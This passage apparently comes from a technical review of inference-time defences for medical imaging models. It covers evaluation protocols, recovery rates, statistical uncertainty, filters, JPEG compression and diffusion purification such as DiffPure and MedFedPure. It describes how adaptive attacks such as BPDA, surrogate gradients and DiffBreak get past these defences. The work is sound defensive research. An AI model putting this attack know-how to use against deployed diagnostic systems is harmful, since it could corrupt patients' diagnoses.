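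The argument that privacy rules out retraining is weakest for a bank that runs its own fraud detector. The bank owns the model, holds the transactions and probably retrains regularly as fraud changes. Financial records are personal data but do not generally fall under Article 9 of the GDPR, and the regulation's recitals recognise fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. The bank must still delete old records, limit access and respect the purposes for which it collected the data. Retraining is possible but hard, mainly for technical reasons. Confirmed fraud is rare, so labels are scarce, and no single perturbation budget describes what a fraudster can do, because the amount of a payment is easy to change but the age of an account is not.

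Whether privacy law allows a face-recognition service to retrain its model depends on how the service obtained the faces. The GDPR treats biometric data as a special category when an organisation uses it to identify people, so the service will usually need explicit consent. Consent to unlock a door with one's face does not cover training the next model. Illinois goes further on retention and requires a private company to destroy biometric identifiers once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Without consent that covers training, the service may not retrain on its customers' faces and would need volunteers or a properly licensed collection. If the service gathered its original images unlawfully, it has a larger problem that an inference-time defence does not fix, because it may have had no right to train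 the model it is still using.

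## Measuring a gain against a fixed attack

An operator choosing an inference-time defence needs to know how much of the lost performance it restores and what it costs on ordinary inputs. The common way to find out is a fixed attack, which Dietrich and McShannon describe as a standard protocol in research on black-box defences. It has four steps:

1. Run the base model on a set of clean test images and record its performance.
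2. Attack the base model, with no defence in place, and store the altered images.
3. Run the stored images through the base model alone and then through each defended system.
4. Run the clean images through each defended system as well, and compare the results.

The protocol takes little compute because the tester generates the attack only once, however many defences are tested. It is also fair in one respect, since every defence faces the same images.

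The tester should store every altered image, including those that failed to fool the base model. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) shows how leaving out the failures can distort a comparison. DEEPSEC, a system for comparing attacks and defences, tested defended models only on images that had already fooled the base model. This left 134 images for an attack called LLC and 1,000 for ILLC, its much stronger iterative version. Against one adversarially trained model, LLC succeeded on 39% of its images (about 52) and ILLC on 16.3% (163), so the weaker attack looked stronger although it had fewer successes.

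### Four numbers and a recovery rate

The protocol produces four numbers for each defence:

| | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | $C$ | $C_d$ |
| Attacked images | $A$ | $A_d$ |

The recovery rate is the share of the loss that the defence restores:

$$R = \frac{A_d - A}{C - A}$$

The ratio is 0 if the defence makes no difference, 1 if it restores performance to its clean level, and negative if it makes performance worse. When the attack did little damage, the denominator is small, so a trivial gain can look like a large recovery.

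The formula leaves out $C_d$, so a defence can have a good recovery rate and still be too harmful to use. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, tested JPEG compression as a defence for a photograph classifier. At one quality setting, the classifier got only 44.97% of clean images right, compared with 84.66% with the trained filters they proposed. Almost every image a hospital processes will be clean, so this loss of accuracy would affect its results every day. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore ask researchers to always report clean accuracy alongside the results under attack.

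### A worked case in thyroid ultrasound

Dietrich and McShannon applied the protocol to their thyroid-nodule model. Their main measure was the Dice score, which compares the set of pixels $P$ that the model marks as nodule with the set $Q$ that a radiologist marked:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap Q|}{|P| + |Q|}$$

The Dice score is 0 if the two regions do not overlap and 1 if they are identical. If each region contains 1,000 pixels and they share 760, the score is 0.76. Dice combines precision, the share of the model's marked pixels that are nodule, and recall, the share of the nodule that the model marked.

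The comparison used one attacked image of each of the 31 nodules in the test set. In this black-box test, the attacker had 500 queries per clip, in 50 rounds of 10, to find the version that lowered the Dice score most. Computing that score requires the correct outline, which a real attacker would have to draw or approximate.

Dietrich and McShannon designed two attacks for ultrasound. The speckle attack imitates the natural grain of ultrasound images. It generates random noise, smooths it, and multiplies it into the image, mostly near the edge of the model's current outline. The frequency attack splits the image into waves of different frequencies, randomly shifts those in a middle band, and reassembles the image.

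Dietrich and McShannon limited the settings of each attack and then measured the change it made, rather than setting the usual perturbation budget. The speckle attack changed some pixels by up to 0.27 of the brightness range, or about 69 levels out of 255, though the typical change was nearer 6 levels. The frequency attack changed no pixel by more than about 0.09 of the range, but it was easier to see. It scored 0.82 on a standard index of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, while the speckle attack scored 0.94.

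They then tested three defences:

- **Denoising** applies a slight blur, followed by a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its 3×3 neighbourhood.
- **Random preprocessing** makes five copies of the image, each randomly resized and blurred, and averages the model's outputs.
- **The ensemble** also makes five copies, but adds small random shifts, noise and brightness changes, and gives more weight to outputs that agree with the majority at each pixel.

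The table gives the averages over the 31 images. HD95 measures the error in the boundary's position, in pixels, so lower is better.

| Images | Defence | Dice | Precision | Recall | HD95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 32.9 |
| Clean | Random preprocessing | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 37.1 |
| Clean | Denoising | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 40.8 |
| Clean | Ensemble | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 37.3 |
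| Speckle attack | None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 47.6 |
| Speckle attack | Random preprocessing | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 48.3 |
| Speckle attack | Denoising | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 49.6 |
| Speckle attack | Ensemble | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 49.1 |
| Frequency attack | None | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 40.9 |
| Frequency attack | Random preprocessing | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 43.7 |
| Frequency attack | Denoising | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 48.5 |
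| Frequency attack | Ensemble | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 43.3 |

The speckle attack lowered the average Dice score by 0.29, and denoising restored 0.10 of that. Dietrich and McShannon report a recovery rate of 35.6%, calculated from unrounded averages, while the rounded ones give 0.10/0.29, or about 34%. The attack's effect varied widely between images, lowering one score by 0.04 and another by 0.78.

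The frequency attack did less damage, and no defence clearly repaired that damage. Dietrich and McShannon suggest that the attack's changes overlap with normal tissue texture, so a filter can't remove one without the other. This is plausible because the attack's frequency band could start as low as 5 repeats across the image, and a blur of the width they used keeps about 99% of the strength of a wave at that frequency. The blur keeps about 65% at 38 repeats and 4% at 102.

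### How certain the gains are

The test used only 31 images. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95% confidence interval for the clean Dice score runs from about 0.69 to 0.83. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that such intervals typically narrow with the square root of the number of cases. Dietrich and McShannon would have needed about 250 nodules to narrow this one to a width of 0.05. The test clips contained 2,788 frames, but frames of the same nodule look much alike, so counting each frame as a separate case would have overstated the certainty of the result.

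The gain from a defence is easier to estimate than the score, because the same images are scored with and without the defence. Some nodules are hard to outline in any condition, and subtracting one score from the other for each image removes much of that variation. For denoising under the speckle attack, the interval for the gain runs from 0.06 to 0.15. If the two averages had come from separate groups of 31 images, the interval would have run from roughly −0.02 to 0.22, and the gain could have been due to chance.

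Dietrich and McShannon computed their intervals by bootstrapping. As *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2023) explains, this means drawing a new sample of the same size from the test results, with repeats allowed, and taking its average. The middle 95% of the averages from many such samples, here 1,000, form the interval.

Dietrich and McShannon also used a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 31 differences by size, ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks of the improvements. If a defence had no effect, the improvements should account for about half of the total. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the defence had no effect. Because each of the six comparisons could produce a false positive, they applied the Bonferroni correction, which amounts to requiring a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.008.

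| Attack | Defence | Gain in Dice | 95% interval | p-value | Reported recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle | Random preprocessing | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.14 | 0.0003 | 29.3% |
| Speckle | Denoising | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.15 | 0.0002 | 35.6% |
| Speckle | Ensemble | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.0017 | 28.2% |
| Frequency | Random preprocessing | 0.016 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.36 | 16.9% |
| Frequency | Denoising | 0.015 | −0.03 to 0.05 | 0.18 | 20.6% |
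| Frequency | Ensemble | 0.009 | −0.02 to 0.04 | 0.26 | 8.1% |

All three defences therefore helped against the stored speckle images. The evidence that denoising was the best of them is weaker, because the intervals overlap almost completely and the tests compared each defence only with no defence. The 36% recovery rate is also imprecise. Even if the loss was exactly 0.29, the interval for the gain corresponds to a recovery of 21% to 52%, and the loss is itself uncertain.

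The results for the frequency attack are inconclusive. The attack caused a drop of only 0.11, so a gain of 0.07, the top of the interval for random preprocessing, would recover more than 60% of it. Dietrich and McShannon conclude that the defences did not mitigate the attack, but the test was too small to distinguish a useless defence from a fairly good one.

Two of the reported recovery rates do not match the averages. Dividing the average gains of 0.016 and 0.015 by the average loss of 0.11 gives about 15% and 14%, not 16.9% and 20.6%, and rounding cannot explain the differences. Dietrich and McShannon may have computed a recovery rate for each image and then averaged the rates. Dividing the average gain by the average loss is safer, because averaging the rates can give a very different answer when some images lost very little. For example, an image that lost 0.01 and gained 0.02 counts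 as a 200% recovery.

### What a single metric hides

Denoising barely changed the Dice score on clean images, lowering it by 0.003. But it raised HD95 on the same images from 32.9 to 40.8 pixels, an increase of nearly a quarter.

The Hausdorff distance between two outlines is the largest distance from a point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. HD95 uses the 95th percentile of these distances instead, so that a few stray points don't decide the result. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021), in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, note that researchers often report such a distance alongside an overlap score such as Dice because the two measure different things. Suppose a model outlines a round nodule of 1,000 pixels perfectly but also marks a separate 60-pixel spot 80 pixels away, which a surgeon or radiologist would care about. The Dice score is still 0.97, but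 HD95 is about 80. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists Dice as potentially misleading where boundaries matter or structures are small.

Every defence increased boundary error, both under the two attacks and on clean images. When calculated with HD95 instead of Dice, the recovery rate of denoising is −13% for the speckle attack and −95% for the frequency attack, which means denoising nearly doubled the damage from the frequency attack. Dietrich and McShannon did not test these differences for significance, and HD95 varied greatly between images, so the size of the effect is uncertain, although its direction was the same in all nine comparisons.

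On clean images, denoising raised recall from 0.76 to 0.81 and lowered precision from 0.81 to 0.76, which means the model drew larger outlines. The speckle attack made the model miss much of the nodule, so anything that enlarged the outlines would have recovered some of the missed tissue. Part of the gain in Dice may therefore come from marking more pixels in general rather than from removing the perturbation. A tester could check this by enlarging the undefended model's outlines by a few pixels and seeing how much of the gain remains.

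Pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels labelled correctly, is a poor measure of the attack's effect because most of the image is background, which the model continued to label correctly. It fell only from 0.95 to 0.92 under the speckle attack and was still 0.92 with each defence.

### Why a fixed attack gives only an upper bound

The results so far describe how the defences handled one set of stored images. An operator is more interested in the worst that any attacker could do within the perturbation budget. Let $s_i(\delta)$ be 1 if the defended system classifies test image $i$ correctly after the perturbation $\delta$, and 0 if not. The worst-case accuracy on $n$ images is

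$$A^*(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} s_i(\delta)$$

A particular attack tries one perturbation $\delta_i$ for each image. The minimum over all permitted perturbations can't be higher than the value at one of them, so $\min s_i(\delta) \leq s_i(\delta_i)$ for every image. Averaging over the images gives

$$A^*(\varepsilon) \leq \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(\delta_i)$$

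The right-hand side is the accuracy the tester measured. Worst-case accuracy is therefore no higher than accuracy under any one attack, and it may be much lower. The same argument works for Dice if $s_i$ is the Dice score of image $i$.

Computing a model's exact worst-case accuracy is generally intractable, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out, so researchers use stronger attacks to bring the upper bound down. Certified methods instead prove a lower bound, which is often far below the true value, according to *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models.

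In an invented test with 100 images, the base model classifies 90 correctly when they are clean and 10 under a fixed attack. With a filter in front, the system classifies 88 clean images and 60 attacked ones correctly, so the recovery rate is (60 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 62.5%. The tester then attacks the filter and the model together, within the same budget, and the system classifies 45 images correctly. Only 25 images are classified correctly under both the fixed attack and the new one. An attacker can choose whichever attack works on a given image, so the worst-case accuracy is at most 25%, although neither attack alone brought it below 45%.

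Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend this image-by-image comparison. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, extend it to a large pool of attacks, keeping the smallest successful perturbation that any attack finds for each image. They warn that a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that one cannot tell which from the standard benchmark.

The recovery rate is harder to interpret than defended accuracy because it depends on two upper bounds. If a better attack on the base model alone reduced its accuracy from 10% to 0%, the filter's recovery rate would rise from 62.5% to 66.7%, although the defended system would be no safer. A recovery rate therefore does not bound a defence's worst-case performance, and rates measured with different attacks are not comparable.

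A fixed attack also favours the defence, because the attacker searched for perturbations that would hurt the base model, and almost any change to the system will make some of them fail. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 50.0% under seven-step PGD computed on the network itself, and 64.2% when the attack was computed on a separately trained copy. Suppose the copy was as vulnerable as the network and had the same clean accuracy, 87.3%. Replacing the copy with the network would then count as a defence with a recovery rate of (64.2 − 50.0)/(87.3 − 50.0), or 38%, even though neither is more robust. CIFAR-10 classification is too different for a direct comparison with the thyroid results, but a recovery of 36% does not by itself show that a system has become harder to attack.

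*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) identifies the same problem in defences that transform the image before classifying it. The transformed system may have as many weaknesses as the original, but in different places, so the stored examples miss them. A stronger attack reduced the accuracy of one published denoiser from 75% to 0%.

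A fixed attack can still show that a defence fails, because worst-case accuracy can be no higher than accuracy on the stored images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call a defence's success against such attacks "necessary but not sufficient". Dietrich and McShannon acknowledge that an attack designed around their defences, or one with more than 500 queries, could be more effective.

### Accuracy must not rise with the budget

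Worst-case accuracy $A^*(\varepsilon)$ can only fall or stay level as the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ grows. If $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$, every perturbation within $\varepsilon_1$ is also within $\varepsilon_2$. The minimum accuracy over the larger set can't be higher than the minimum over the smaller one, so $A^*(\varepsilon_2) \leq A^*(\varepsilon_1)$.

This gives readers a quick check on published tables. Suppose the tester in the invented example reports these results for the filtered system:

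| Perturbation budget | Images classified correctly out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 70 |
| 4/255 | 60 |
| 8/255 | 66 |

The last figure, 66 correct at 8/255, can't be the worst case, because an attacker with that budget could reuse the images made at 4/255, which would leave 60 correct. The tester can often lower the bound further by comparing the two sets of results image by image. If 10 of the 34 images misclassified at 8/255 were classified correctly at 4/255, then 50 images were misclassified in at least one test, and accuracy at 8/255 is at most 50%.

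Carlini found an error of this kind in DEEPSEC's results. An attack on handwritten digits succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. A budget of 0.6 is enough to turn any image grey, so the attack was clearly failing to use it.

With a fixed attack, accuracy can rise as the perturbation grows, even if the tester makes no mistake. A larger perturbation does more harm to the base model, but it may transfer less well to the defended system or be easier for a filter to remove. The rise then shows that the figures do not measure the worst case. A small rise may also be chance, since many attacks and defences involve random choices. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of FGSM 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

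A weak attack can also pass the check, because it too may do steadily more damage as its budget grows. Results at several budgets are also useful because the best defence at one budget may not be the best at another. On CIFAR-10, Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget beyond the benchmark's usual value and found that 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Dietrich and McShannon did not report results at separate attack strengths, so their tables don't show whether damage grows with the budget or whether the ranking of defences changes.

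## Cleaning or rebuilding the input

A hospital that can only send images to a model and read its outputs can still change the images before sending them. The oldest defences of this kind are ordinary image filters. More recent ones reconstruct the whole image with a generative model or compute a separate correction for each input.

### Filters, rounding and compression

Adversarial perturbations often vary sharply from one pixel to the next, while most of what a person recognises in an image varies slowly. Filters exploit this difference. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3×3 neighbourhood, and the simplest kind of blur replaces it with the average. Consider a patch of almost uniform grey tissue, with a median and an average of 120:

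$$\begin{pmatrix}120&121&119\\122&120&121\\118&120&119\end{pmatrix}$$

The table shows what each filter does to the centre pixel after three different attacks.

| Attack | Centre pixel after the attack | After the median filter | After the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the centre pixel by 80 | 200 | 120 | 128.9 |
| Raise and lower alternate pixels by 8 | 128 | 126 | 120.9 |
| Raise all nine pixels by 8 | 128 | 128 | 128 |

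The median filter completely removes a single extreme pixel, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can't make a change that large. The filter does poorly on the chequered pattern, where the nine values in order are 112, 113, 113, 114, 126, 127, 127, 128 and 128, so the median is 126, one of the raised pixels. The blur nearly cancels this pattern. Neither filter helps when the attacker shifts every pixel in the neighbourhood in the same direction.

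Reducing the bit depth means rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. If the levels are 32 apart, a pixel at 125 rounds to 128, and it still does after a change of 8 in either direction. But a pixel at 110 rounds to 96, and raising it to 118 moves the result to 128, so rounding turns a change of 8 into a change of 32. About half of all brightness values are close enough to the boundary between two levels for this to happen. Rounding therefore works well on images that are nearly black and white, as Schmidt and colleagues found with handwritten digits, but is risky on a scan with many shades of grey.

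JPEG compression applies a similar rounding to patterns instead of pixels. It splits the image into blocks 8 pixels square and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from flat to finely chequered. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a set number, usually larger for finer patterns, and rounds the result. A fine pattern with a strength of 12 and a divisor of 40 gives 0.3, which rounds to 0, so the pattern disappears. If the attacker raises the strength to 22, the result is 0.55, which rounds to 1, and the decoded image contains the pattern at a strength of 1 × 40 = 40.

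Guo, Rana and colleagues popularised these defences in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018). They tested cropping, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and two methods that rebuild the image. One fits a smoother image to a random sample of the pixels, and the other assembles the image from small patches of clean images. The rebuilding methods worked best, and the best defence stopped most attacks by an opponent who knew the classifier but not the transformation. Within months, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the transformations and the classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0%.

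Their attack used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). PGD needs a gradient, but rounding has no useful gradient because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. With BPDA, the attacker runs the real filter when computing the model's output, but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. Often that function just returns the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this substitution works on averaging, blurring and JPEG compression because their output stays close to their input.

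### When the filter erases the finding

A median filter treats an attacker's pixels and a lesion the same way. If a bright spot 2 pixels square lies on dark tissue, at most four of the nine pixels in any 3×3 window are bright, so the median is dark everywhere and the spot disappears. A spot 3 pixels square loses its corners, leaving a cross of five pixels. A straight line one pixel wide, which a hairline fracture might produce, also disappears.

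Some important findings in medical images can be only a pixel or two wide. Microaneurysms, the earliest visible sign of diabetic eye disease, are at most about 125 micrometres across. A typical photograph covers roughly 13 millimetres of retina. If the software shrinks it to 224 pixels across, each pixel covers 58 micrometres, so even a large microaneurysm is only about two pixels wide. Filtering the photograph before shrinking it would preserve the microaneurysm but remove only very fine patterns, which the shrinking would largely average away anyway.

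Filters need no training data, which is their main advantage where privacy is a concern. The hospital still needs some clean images with known diagnoses to check that the chosen strength does not hide disease. It should deliberately include small and faint lesions, because a random sample might contain too few of them. Filters also need so little computation that they can run on any computer. But they may achieve little. In the thyroid study, a blur followed by a median filter recovered only about a third of the loss from one fixed attack and made the outlines less accurate.

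### How DiffPure rebuilds an image

Purification uses a generative model that has learned what a certain kind of image usually looks like, whereas a filter treats every image alike. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known purifier, DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model. A developer trains a diffusion model by adding random noise to clean images and adjusting a network until it can estimate the noise. The training requires many images but no diagnoses.

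DiffPure first buries the perturbation in noise. For an attacked image $x_a$, it computes

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise, and $t^*$ sets how much is added, from 0 for none to 1 for an image that is almost pure noise. $\alpha(t^*)$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ rises. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used $t^* = 0.1$. With the usual noise schedule, $\alpha$ is then about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker can change any pixel by at most 8 of these levels.

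DiffPure then removes the noise in about 100 small steps, each of which updates the image as follows:

$$x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[x + 2\,s(x,t)\big]\Delta t + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,\Delta t}\;z$$

The network's output $s(x,t)$ points towards images that are more probable at that noise level. The noise schedule sets the rate $\beta(t)$, $\Delta t$ is the step size of 0.001, and $z$ is a small amount of fresh noise. After the last step, the classifier receives the cleaned image. The same purifier can work with any classifier for the same kind of image.

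### How much noise to add

More noise hides more of the perturbation, but also more of the image. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and attacked images easier to tell apart. This doesn't guarantee that they are nearly identical at the noise level DiffPure uses. A second result limits how far the purified image $\hat{x}$ can be from the clean image $x$. With high probability,

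$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \leq \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1} + C_2\,\gamma$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$, and the constants depend on the image size and the network. The limit is lowest when there is no noise at all. It therefore explains why too much noise is harmful, but offers no proof that purification removes an attack. For CIFAR-10 at $t^* = 0.1$, the middle term alone is more than seven times the length of the largest perturbation allowed at 8/255.

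The noise hides the attacker's change to each pixel, but a rough calculation shows that the overall pattern is still detectable. Suppose the attacker shifts all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels, which the noising formula shrinks to about 7.6. Someone who knew both the original image and the perturbation could add up these shifts with their signs matched, for a total of about 23,000. The noise would add a random amount to this total, with a standard deviation of only about 2,300, or a tenth of the total. Purification therefore works only if the denoiser does not treat the pattern as part of the image.

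Small lesions are much harder to distinguish from noise. In a grey-scale scan with the same noise, a lesion 2 pixels square and 30 levels brighter than its surroundings stands out by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 6.9 for an equally bright lesion 10 pixels square. A denoiser replaces whatever the noise has hidden with what was typical in its training images. If those images showed mostly healthy tissue, it may well replace the smaller lesion with healthy tissue. Unlike a blurred scan, the result would look sharp and give no hint that anything was missing.

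Experiments show the same trade-off in classification accuracy. *ADBM* (2024) tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 against an attack that computed gradients through the entire purifier. Raising the noise from 100 to 150 of the usual 1,000 steps improved accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 49.0%, but lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same pattern on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs.

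### How stronger attacks lowered DiffPure's figures

DiffPure initially seemed to do better than adversarial training. Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same type that used no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, the figures were 40.9% and 37.9%. To their credit, they attempted an adaptive attack, which many earlier papers on purification had avoided.

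Such an attack is difficult because the gradient has to pass through about a hundred runs of the denoising network. The standard calculation stores the intermediate results of every run, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation to reconstruct those results but can introduce numerical errors. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) instead computed the gradient through a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the standard calculation fits in memory. At each step of the attack, it averaged the gradient over 20 random runs to reduce the effect of DiffPure's randomness.

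The table shows how DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depends on the attack. *ADBM* reports a different clean accuracy from Nie and colleagues, so small differences between papers mean little.

| Attack | Tested by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nie and colleagues | 89.0% |
| Fixed attack on the classifier alone | Nie and colleagues | 89.6% |
| BPDA | Nie and colleagues | 81.4% |
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Nie and colleagues | 70.6% |
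| AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | Lee and Kim | 63.6% |
| PGD, surrogate gradients | Lee and Kim | 46.8% |
| Full gradients | *ADBM* | 42.2% |

Under the fixed attack, the undefended classifier got none of the images right, while DiffPure appears to recover all the lost accuracy. Its accuracy is slightly higher than on clean images because Nie and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and accuracy under attack on 512 images. An operator who relied only on the fixed attack would expect about twice the accuracy that DiffPure has under the strongest attack in the table.

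BPDA computes gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged. This works well on filters but poorly on diffusion purifiers, because *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that a diffusion purifier substantially changes even clean images, which gives the attacker a bad gradient. Several earlier purifiers got their published scores because of this weakness in the attack. Lee and Kim reduced the score of DISCO, which predicts clean pixel colours from the surrounding area, from 47.2% under BPDA to 0% under a different attack.

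They also retested GDMP, a diffusion purifier with an extra term that keeps the output similar to the input. Its developers added this term to preserve the content of the image, which any hospital worried about purification erasing lesions would also want.

| Similarity that the guidance preserves | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no guidance) | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
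| Pixel values | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Visual structure | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

The closer the purifier stayed to its input, the higher its clean accuracy and the lower its accuracy under the stronger attack. This trade-off did not appear under BPDA. The tests used only small photographs, but I expect the trade-off to be at least as severe in medical scans, because a purifier with no information about which details are medically important can't keep a faint lesion while removing an equally faint perturbation.

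How a purifier compares with adversarial training depends on the dataset. In Lee and Kim's tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored 46.8% under attack, while the best adversarially trained network of the same type scored 66.0%. On photographs of house numbers, the scores were 34.3% and 60.9%. On ImageNet at 4/255, they were nearly equal under attack, at 38.7% and 39.1%, but DiffPure was more accurate on clean images, at 71.5% against 63.9%. Lee and Kim's own purifier, which cleans each image eight times with gradually increasing noise, reached 55.8% under attack on CIFAR-10 and 42.2% on ImageNet.

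Combining purification with adversarial training may not help. Nie and colleagues found that purification made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Lee and Kim used surrogate gradients and found that it made such classifiers less robust. One scored 69.0% on its own and 58.2% with a purifier.

### What purification actually does to an attack

Some of DiffPure's resistance comes from randomness rather than from cleaning. When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the denoising steps, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests this further by giving the attacker the purifier's random numbers in advance. It concludes that diffusion purifiers mainly evade the attacker's best directions and "lack the ability to purify adversarial perturbations". This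 fits the evidence well for an attacker who optimises against the purifier, but seems to me too strong for fixed attacks, which DiffPure clearly neutralises.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how purifiers respond to small changes around an image and reports a compatible result. The purifier weakened or redirected the perturbation in most places, but rarely restored the original image. A radiologist should therefore not assume that a purified scan matches the scan before the attack, and a hospital that purifies images should keep the unpurified versions.

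Attackers can also choose perturbations that noise hides poorly. The noise is equally strong at every scale, but images have much more contrast in their broad shapes than in their fine detail, so the broad shapes survive and the denoiser keeps them. DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis and colleagues (2025), uses slow variations across the image and limits them by perceived similarity instead of by the change to each pixel. According to *TARO* (2026), it reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, and did the same to a purifier that removes the noise in a single step. These results are not comparable with those at 8/255, because DiffBreak is not subject to that limit. They still matter in practice, since a real attacker has to avoid notice but has no reason to respect a limit on each pixel. *TARO* proposes a purifier that held up substantially better in its own tests.

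The accuracy of purifiers within the usual budgets is also uncertain. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which adjusts the noise to each image, uses surrogate gradients in all its experiments. *ADBM* had criticised the surrogate for not computing the full gradient, so a better attack might lower such scores, as happened to DiffPure. But better attacks need a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful attack on a diffusion purifier that started from 64 correctly classified images and took two days on two data-centre processors. The purifier's output also varied so much between runs that it sometimes caused errors on images the classifier would otherwise have got right.

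Running a purifier is also slow, though much faster than attacking one. With DiffPure, Nie and colleagues measured 10.6 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image on one graphics processor, compared with 0.055 seconds without it. An ImageNet photograph took 17.1 seconds. A hospital could wait that long for one chest X-ray, but a CT scan with 300 slices would take about 86 minutes at the same speed. Newer hardware and faster diffusion models would shorten this, as would skipping images that look normal.

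### MedFedPure on brain MRI

*Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) lists a study that tried DiffPure on medical images, for the classification of metastatic tissue. Karami, Nemati and colleagues (2025), in *MedFedPure*, built a more complete system for hospitals that train a model together by federated learning. At each hospital, three ResNet-18 networks classify the scans jointly, and a small additional network sets the weight of each one. A detector flags suspicious scans, and a diffusion purifier cleans only those.

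The detector is a masked autoencoder. It divides each scan into squares of 16×16 pixels. During training, it hides about three quarters of the squares and learns to reconstruct them from the rest. Karami and colleagues trained it only on clean scans, so it should reconstruct attacked scans less accurately. The system flags scans with a large reconstruction error and applies more purification steps to those with the largest errors.

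Karami and colleagues tested MedFedPure on Br35H, a public collection of 3,000 brain scans with and without tumours. They attacked it using seven-step PGD with a budget of 0.015, or just under 4 brightness levels.

| System | Clean scans | Attacked scans |
|---|---|---|
| pFedDef | 98.33% | 49.50% |
| MedFedPure | 97.67% | 87.33% |

The abstract describes this as an improvement from 49.50% to 87.33%, but the lower figure is the score of pFedDef, a rival system that combines federated learning with adversarial training, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of switching the defence on. Karami and colleagues give no score for their own classifier on attacked brain scans without the detector and purifier, so nobody can calculate a recovery rate.

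The flagging rule makes it harder still to tell what the purifier contributed. On Br35H, the system flags the 18% of scans with the largest reconstruction errors. If Karami and colleagues ranked a test set in which every scan was attacked, 82% of the attacked scans reached the classifier unpurified. Even with every purified scan classified correctly, the system would have needed about 85% accuracy on the rest to reach 87.33% overall. In that case, most of the robustness came from the classifier or from a weak attack. The paper also describes a fixed error threshold, which could have flagged many more of the attacked scans. A hospital would need a fixed threshold because it can't rank a patient's scan against scans that haven't arrived. If it set the threshold to flag the 18% of clean scans with the largest errors, the purifier would redraw almost one clean scan in five.

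The classifier may also have differed from an ordinary base model, because the training procedure includes an optional step that purifies suspicious images before the classifier learns from them. Karami and colleagues write that local training lets the networks adapt to perturbed inputs. A hospital that added the same detector and purifier to a finished commercial product might therefore see a smaller gain.

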